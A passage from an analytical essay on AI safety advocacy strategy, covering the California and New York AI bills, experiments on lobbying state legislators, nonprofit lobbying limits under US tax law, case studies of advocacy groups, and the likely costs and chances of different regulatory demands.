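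Good evidence supports the sceptical reading. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks, and those five had all published at least a draft before SB 53 passed. Most already issued reports with their main models. ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reported that Wiener had presented SB 1047 as a way to codify commitments companies had already made. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who supported the bill, wrote that most of its safeguards amounted to having a policy, publishing it and following it.

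But if SB 1047 mostly repeated promises the companies had already made, they probably opposed it so fiercely because of what would happen if they broke one. A company can drop a voluntary framework when business is bad, but the framework becomes a legal liability once a court can award damages for ignoring it. The industry's victories fit this explanation. In both states it failed to stop the publication requirements but succeeded in opposing damages, audits and large fines.

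Before the laws, companies also did not always keep their commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later, whereas SB 53 requires the report by the day of release. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and they risked losing their shares if they refused. California now protects some safety staff who report concerns to the attorney general. No American law had previously required developers to report a critical incident to a state, or to tell one about the risks of models they used only internally, though these duties are modest.

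Developers that signed the EU's code of practice had already accepted some similar duties before Newsom signed SB 53, so complying with the California law cost them less. Meta had refused to sign the code, so SB 53 probably changed its obligations more. The law also keeps developers from quietly abandoning their frameworks, because they now have to publish and defend the change.

So the sceptical reading is mostly right about the safety plans and wrong about incident reports, whistleblowers and false statements. But the industry did better than the advocates overall. Both states dropped the ban on unreasonable risk and the outside audit, the two duties most likely to stop a dangerous release.

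It is also unclear how much of the gain is due to small groups. They sponsored the California bills and kept pressing the issue after the veto, when Wiener could have dropped it. Without them, the governor's experts might have had no text to improve. But they had a powerful ally in the governor, who had commissioned a report and needed to act on it, and the support of one frontier developer. They lost the closest test without these advantages, SB 1047 in September 2024, when Anthropic was lukewarm and the governor was undecided.

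SB 53 doesn't seem to have made a stronger law harder to pass, since the new bills can build on reporting channels, definitions and an enforcement role that already exist. California has also passed laws to register AI auditors and set standards for them, which makes mandatory audits easier to propose. The hacks of summer 2026 are probably the main reason for the new push, and legislators might have responded to them without SB 53. But they would have had to write a law from scratch while companies argued over what a frontier model is.

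## Tactics for a small AI safety budget

In the California and New York campaigns, sponsors drafted text, lobbied legislators and recruited allies all at once, so no one can tell which of these activities worked. Researchers have tested some of them separately by randomly choosing which legislators a campaign would contact. A small group could afford to copy most of these experiments, but they involved state bills that few people had heard of.

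### Experiments on state legislators

Daniel Bergan, a political communication researcher at Michigan State University, worked with the American Cancer Society on its campaign for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. He randomly chose which legislators the campaign would ask constituents to email, as he explains in Bridge Michigan's *Want tougher gun laws*. The experiment covered 120 legislators and two pivotal votes, according to Magee's review *Experiments in Advocacy* (2020). The essay *Writing your representatives* puts the effect of about three emails per legislator at 20 percentage points.

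Three emails may be a lot in New Hampshire, where a legislator has only about 3,000 constituents. The estimate is also imprecise, because in a simple comparison of two groups of 60 on one vote, chance alone could move the difference by about 18 points either way. The true effect could be quite small.

In 2011 Bergan and Richard Cole ran a similar test with phone calls, on a Michigan bill that required schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and connected those who supported it to their legislator's office. The researchers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls to each legislator they targeted, and none to a control group. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) reports that the targeted legislators were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. At that rate, calls to ten legislators would produce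 about one extra vote, and the 2006 bill on California's pre-filled tax returns reportedly fell one vote short.

Extra calls made no detectable difference. With 148 legislators in four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, but a small campaign should still prefer a few calls to many offices over many calls to a few. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, a survey of state legislators, supports this approach by finding that the number of messages had no effect on their responses to prominent issues and a negative effect on obscure ones, perhaps because an extra email now takes almost no effort to send.

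In 2015, doctoral student Adam Zelizer tested whether expertise, rather than pressure, could win legislators' support for bills. He became an unpaid intern for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs in a southern state, wrote one-page reports on 16 veterans' bills, and discussed four of them, chosen at random, with each of 76 legislators. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1% of the others, or about one extra cosponsor for every 19 briefings on a bill (Zelizer, *Legislating while Learning*, 2018). After a second experiment, he told the Niskanen Center that he estimated the effect on legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed was about 60% as large (*Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, 2022).

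Legislators responded to what the briefings contained. One report pointed out flaws in how a bill was drafted, and legislators who received it became less likely to support the bill. But the other briefings persuaded mainly legislators already inclined to agree. Zelizer also had no competition, because none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. And cosponsors don't guarantee a law. Only six of the 16 bills reached the House floor.

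*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) then tested whether lobbyists could get the same result. In the first experiment, a disabled veteran who advocated for other veterans briefed some legislators in person, and a legislative staffer gave others the same information. In the other three, professional lobbyists for colleges sent legislators research and asked them to tweet support for funding.

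| Experiment | Measure of support | Control group | Contacted by lobbyist | Briefed by staffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' bills, 2016 | Cosponsored | 16.3% | 13.5% | 26.7% |
| College funding, 2016 | Tweeted | 2.9% | 1.4% | – |
| College funding, 2017 | Tweeted | 3.4% | 2.4% | – |
| Student aid, 2018 | Tweeted | 0% | 0% | – |

Camp and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that legislators trust their own staff more than lobbyists. By chance, the staffer briefed legislators on more of the bills that were popular anyway. After the researchers adjusted for this, his effect was 4 percentage points (standard error 3.1), which is consistent with zero. The result for the advocate is firmer. His adjusted effect was −1.2 points (standard error 2.1), so a gain of more than about 3 points is unlikely.

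Other lobbyists have done better. In *Social Lobbying*, a lobbying firm met randomly chosen officials outside their offices, and these officials more often supported its client's policy in public. Camp and colleagues note that the same lobbying inside the capitol did not work. In their own experiments, they tested only late-stage lobbying, when legislators had mostly settled the text. They also left party leaders out of some experiments, in one case because the lobbyist needed to contact all of them, evidently thinking they mattered most.

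### What carries over to an AI bill

The phone experiment is most relevant to a little-known state bill, such as one that protects contractors who report safety problems at AI companies. Few constituents will have called about it, so a handful of calls could stand out. Bergan expects smaller effects on well-publicised, polarising issues. It is also much harder to get noticed in Congress, where members' offices were already receiving 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013.

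*Writing your representatives* nevertheless extrapolates from the two experiments to estimate that changing the outcome of one vote would take about $3.1 million worth of messages in California and $58 million in Congress, including the value of volunteers' time. It warns that nobody can simply buy a law at that price. Its model also assumes that each message adds to the effect, which the Michigan results don't support.

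A campaign can at least get people to write to politicians about a heated subject. In *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues ran an experiment with 119,362 supporters of the main British campaign against Brexit and found that mass emails affected whether they lobbied their MPs. This result doesn't show whether the MPs listened.

The bigger problem is that the experiments measured legislators' support, and SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all had enough votes to pass. Advocates' setbacks came in negotiations over the text and with the governors. Ten extra votes for SB 1047 probably wouldn't have persuaded Newsom to sign it.

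Zelizer's findings apply best to legislators who already favour an AI rule but don't know enough to argue for it. On a contested bill, industry lobbyists will brief the same legislators, so the effect may be smaller. If legislators trust neutral sources more, advocates should put some effort into helping legislative staff and official expert panels, such as Newsom's, whose report Wiener used to rebuild his bill.

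### How much a nonprofit may spend on lobbying

A charity registered under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code can offer its donors a tax deduction, but lobbying can't be a substantial part of what it does. The IRS judges this case by case, and counts volunteers' time as well as money. A charity can choose a fixed limit instead, which the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* sets out. It may then spend 20% of its first $500,000 on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the $500,000 after that and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million in total. For a charity that spends $5 million a year,

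limit = $100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + 5% × $3.5 million = $400,000

No more than a quarter of the limit can go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators (Political Law Briefing, 2026).

| Charity's yearly spending | Lobbying limit | Share of spending | Grassroots part |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% | $25,000 |
| $1 million | $175,000 | 17.5% | $43,750 |
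| $5 million | $400,000 | 8% | $100,000 |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% | $250,000 |

A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and if it keeps doing so over four years it can lose its tax exemption. The limit applies to attempts to influence legislation, so most research and comments on agency rules don't count towards it.

Social welfare organisations, registered under section 501(c)(4), may lobby as much as they like. They may also campaign in elections if that isn't their main activity, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2024) explains. The same rules apply to trade associations, so industry groups can also lobby without limit. But donors can't deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4) as charitable donations, and many foundations can't give to one. Many advocates therefore run a charity for research alongside a separate lobbying group. They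 need to set this up early, because a charity that loses its status for excessive lobbying can't become a 501(c)(4), according to the IRS.

### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. It wanted Congress to license advanced AI, with independent audits and emergency powers, and its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices in two years. Three offices accepted its edits to draft bills, including one that gave a safety office wider powers. A former employee admitted that nobody really knows how much difference the group made.

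The former employee blames both the Center and its funders. The Center hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and lost two founding team members amid disagreements over direction. But the former employee also estimated that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy. Donors tend to see research as safer because failed research mostly wastes money, while failed advocacy can produce a bad law or make an issue partisan.

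A former employee has reason to stress the funders' share of the blame, but the warning seems valid. A few rich donors can solve the free-rider problem that Olson described, but a group that depends on them may not survive if two or three lose interest. A dated record of changes to bills would reassure these donors much more than a count of meetings, and it takes little work to keep.

### Encode's coalition and OpenAI's subpoenas

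Sneha Revanur founded Encode at 15 as a network of unpaid students. By her account, the group struggled to turn volunteers' energy into results, so it began bringing together people who already had a stake in AI policy. Its allies against preemption have included family-first conservatives, mothers whose children died after using AI companions, Hollywood actors and Nashville singers.

Revanur believes that SB 1047 had to fail for SB 53 to succeed, because the first campaign built a relationship with Wiener's office and led Newsom to appoint his experts. Encode also takes credit for getting SB 53 to cover models that companies use only internally. The order of events fits both claims, but Encode, like any advocacy group, has reason to emphasise its successes. Revanur's motto, "If you do everything, you will win", won't help a group that can afford only two or three tactics.

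In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena from OpenAI on Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Encode also received one, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). OpenAI used its lawsuit with Elon Musk to seek information from several of its critics. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Calvin said the company demanded his communications about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, and he called this intimidation.

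OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that subpoenas are standard in litigation and that the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with a commercial rival. Messages to legislators about a transparency bill had much less connection to the lawsuit than a question about funding from Musk would have had.

The subpoenas didn't stop the bill, and the publicity brought Encode more attention than it had ever had. But the subpoenas strained a very small team, whose members worried that private conversations with legislators would leak. Revanur kept her public response restrained because she expected to face OpenAI's lobbyists again in other states. Groups that plan to oppose large companies should budget for a lawyer and assume that opponents may read their messages.

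### Ranking the tactics

The table ranks six tactics for a group that spends $1 million to $2 million a year. The costs are rough estimates based on an assumed $200,000 a year for an experienced employee, including overheads.

| Tactic | Yearly cost | Evidence that it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Defending existing law | $200,000–$400,000 | Strong: current policy usually survives | Only helps where a good law exists |
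| 2. Supplying expertise to sympathetic officials | $200,000–$600,000 | Moderate: experiments gave mixed results | Rarely converts opponents |
| 3. Preparing text for use after an incident | $50,000–$200,000 | Moderate: several cases, no experiments | The wait may be long |
| 4. Building coalitions | $100,000–$300,000 | Moderate: broad sides attract officials | Partners want different things |
| 5. Drafting and sponsoring a narrow bill | $300,000–$800,000 | Limited: a few cases | Opponents can weaken the text |
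| 6. Public campaigns | $50,000 for targeted calls; millions for advertising | Good for calls on obscure state bills, poor otherwise | Attention fades |

Protecting existing law comes first because the side defending the status quo has an advantage. Much of the work is checking large budget and defence bills for clauses like the one that stopped California from expanding its pre-filled tax returns.

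Expertise is valuable to officials because they have little time to study AI. The Center for AI Policy's director estimated that an average congressional staffer can spend only 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about it. A one-page brief and a usable amendment therefore suit staffers better than a long report. Donors get meetings more easily than other constituents do, so a group without donors to bring along has to get access by being useful to officials.

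Drafting legislation in advance is cheap, and California's response to the 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows its value. Within months, the governor's experts recommended several duties that legislators had already drafted for SB 1047. The Center for AI Policy had planned to have a bill ready for a crisis, but it closed the year before one came. A group that chooses this tactic needs enough money in reserve to stay open until a crisis comes.

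The Center's director also advised endorsing only bills with sponsors from both parties. Safety advocates had worked with the Biden administration on an executive order, which Trump then repealed, and some advocates think this collaboration turned Republicans against the cause. Waiting for a Republican sponsor can delay a bill or kill it, but a law that both parties supported is more likely to survive the next election.

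Narrow bills rank below coalitions mainly because SB 53 lost so much before it passed. A contract lobbyist can help, and the $30,000 Bankman spent on one was well spent even though his bill failed.

Public campaigns come last because advertising is expensive and opponents can buy more of it, but small campaigns can still be efficient. In an experiment by the political scientist Hahrie Han, described by Magee, 3.7% of a health-reform group's members signed a pledge after a standard email, compared with 11% when the email quoted the member's own past comments. *Constituent pressure may be more effective than lobbying* (Smith, 2015), by a former Missouri state senator, favours constituent contacts over campaign contributions, which had no statistically significant effect on policy.

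### Extinction or everyday harms

AI safety groups disagree about whether to talk to the public about extinction or about harms people can already see. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab published a randomised trial that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different AI harms. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

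Fear may be part of the reason. Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline emailed 101,451 people about climate change. Messages about threats to readers' health or food made them more concerned about the climate, but reduced the number who signed a petition by 13% and 15%. In a later experiment, describing the benefits of action increased signatures. A campaign that polls only for worry could therefore choose a message that makes its supporters less likely to act.

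Politicians seem to respond differently. ControlAI, a British group with three people working on this, talked to parliamentarians about catastrophic risk and persuaded more than 100 of them, from several parties, to publicly back AI safety measures. Politicians risk little by signing a statement, and Britain still has no AI law. But the campaign suggests that advocates can usefully raise extinction in private meetings, where an expert has time to explain it.

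Using both messages doesn't appear to backfire. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. The British trial came out before the Hugging Face attack in July. Loss of control was then hypothetical for most people, so its low score may be out of date.

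The best public message is probably a concrete harm that the proposed rule would address. The Hugging Face attack, unlike electricity bills, gives a legislator a direct reason to support safety tests for models. Advocates should tell officials their whole case, including extinction if that is their main worry. A group that talks about extinction in private but only about electricity bills in public would look dishonest if a subpoena exposed its messages.

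### Three demands and what they would cost

The opposition to a rule depends heavily on what it would cost developers. The contest model gives a sense of scale. Suppose that disclosure would cost the industry $20 million in total, independent testing $500 million and a binding slowdown $50 billion, and that advocates spend $2 million on each. (The industry costs are invented.)

| Demand | Assumed cost to industry | Industry's best reply | Advocates' chance |
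|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | $20m | $4.3m | 32% |
| Independent testing | $500m | $30m | 6% |
| Binding slowdown | $50bn | $314m | 0.6% |

In this model, a demand that costs the industry 100 times as much is a tenth as likely to succeed. A slowdown could therefore still be the better choice for a donor who thinks it would do more than ten times as much good as testing. But the model leaves out help from officials and events, so the real odds could be quite different.

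Disclosure is the easiest of the three, since California and New York already require it and Anthropic endorsed California's law. If a group took the same text to another state, trade associations would probably oppose it, while most developers would stay quiet or ask for a federal law instead. Two employees and a contract lobbyist could probably run that campaign for about $500,000 a year. Widening California's definition of a critical incident may be more useful, since the current one may not cover the Hugging Face attack. Developers would probably fight that change harder, because every extra report could become evidence in a lawsuit. Federal preemption could undo all this work, so some of the money should go to fighting it in Washington.

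Independent testing has a better chance than the model's 6% estimate, because California's new bills have revived the idea. Encode also says Illinois has passed legislation on third-party audits. Opponents will therefore probably focus less on whether to test than on who does the testing and whether auditors need a licence.

The argument over AI rules would continue for years after a law passed, while officials wrote the standards and businesses sent them most of the comments. A group would need at least two people with technical knowledge throughout that period. It should budget $1 million to $2 million a year for four or five years, which a modestly funded group can afford, though it would have little left for anything else.

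A small group cannot win a binding slowdown by itself. Developers that endorse a slower pace may still resist a law that would take away their own lead, and Sacks and others who favour light regulation would oppose government control over training regardless of what the companies said. California's proposed moratorium on self-improving AI would immediately face lawsuits and attempts at federal preemption. A serious national campaign would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which only the networks with very rich donors could afford.

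A small group can afford to work out the details of a slowdown in AI development. A law would have to define when a model is helping to build its successor, specify who checks for this, and set the conditions for ending a pause. For a few hundred thousand dollars, the group could draft the law, test the draft with engineers and lawyers, and find a sponsor in each party before the next serious incident.
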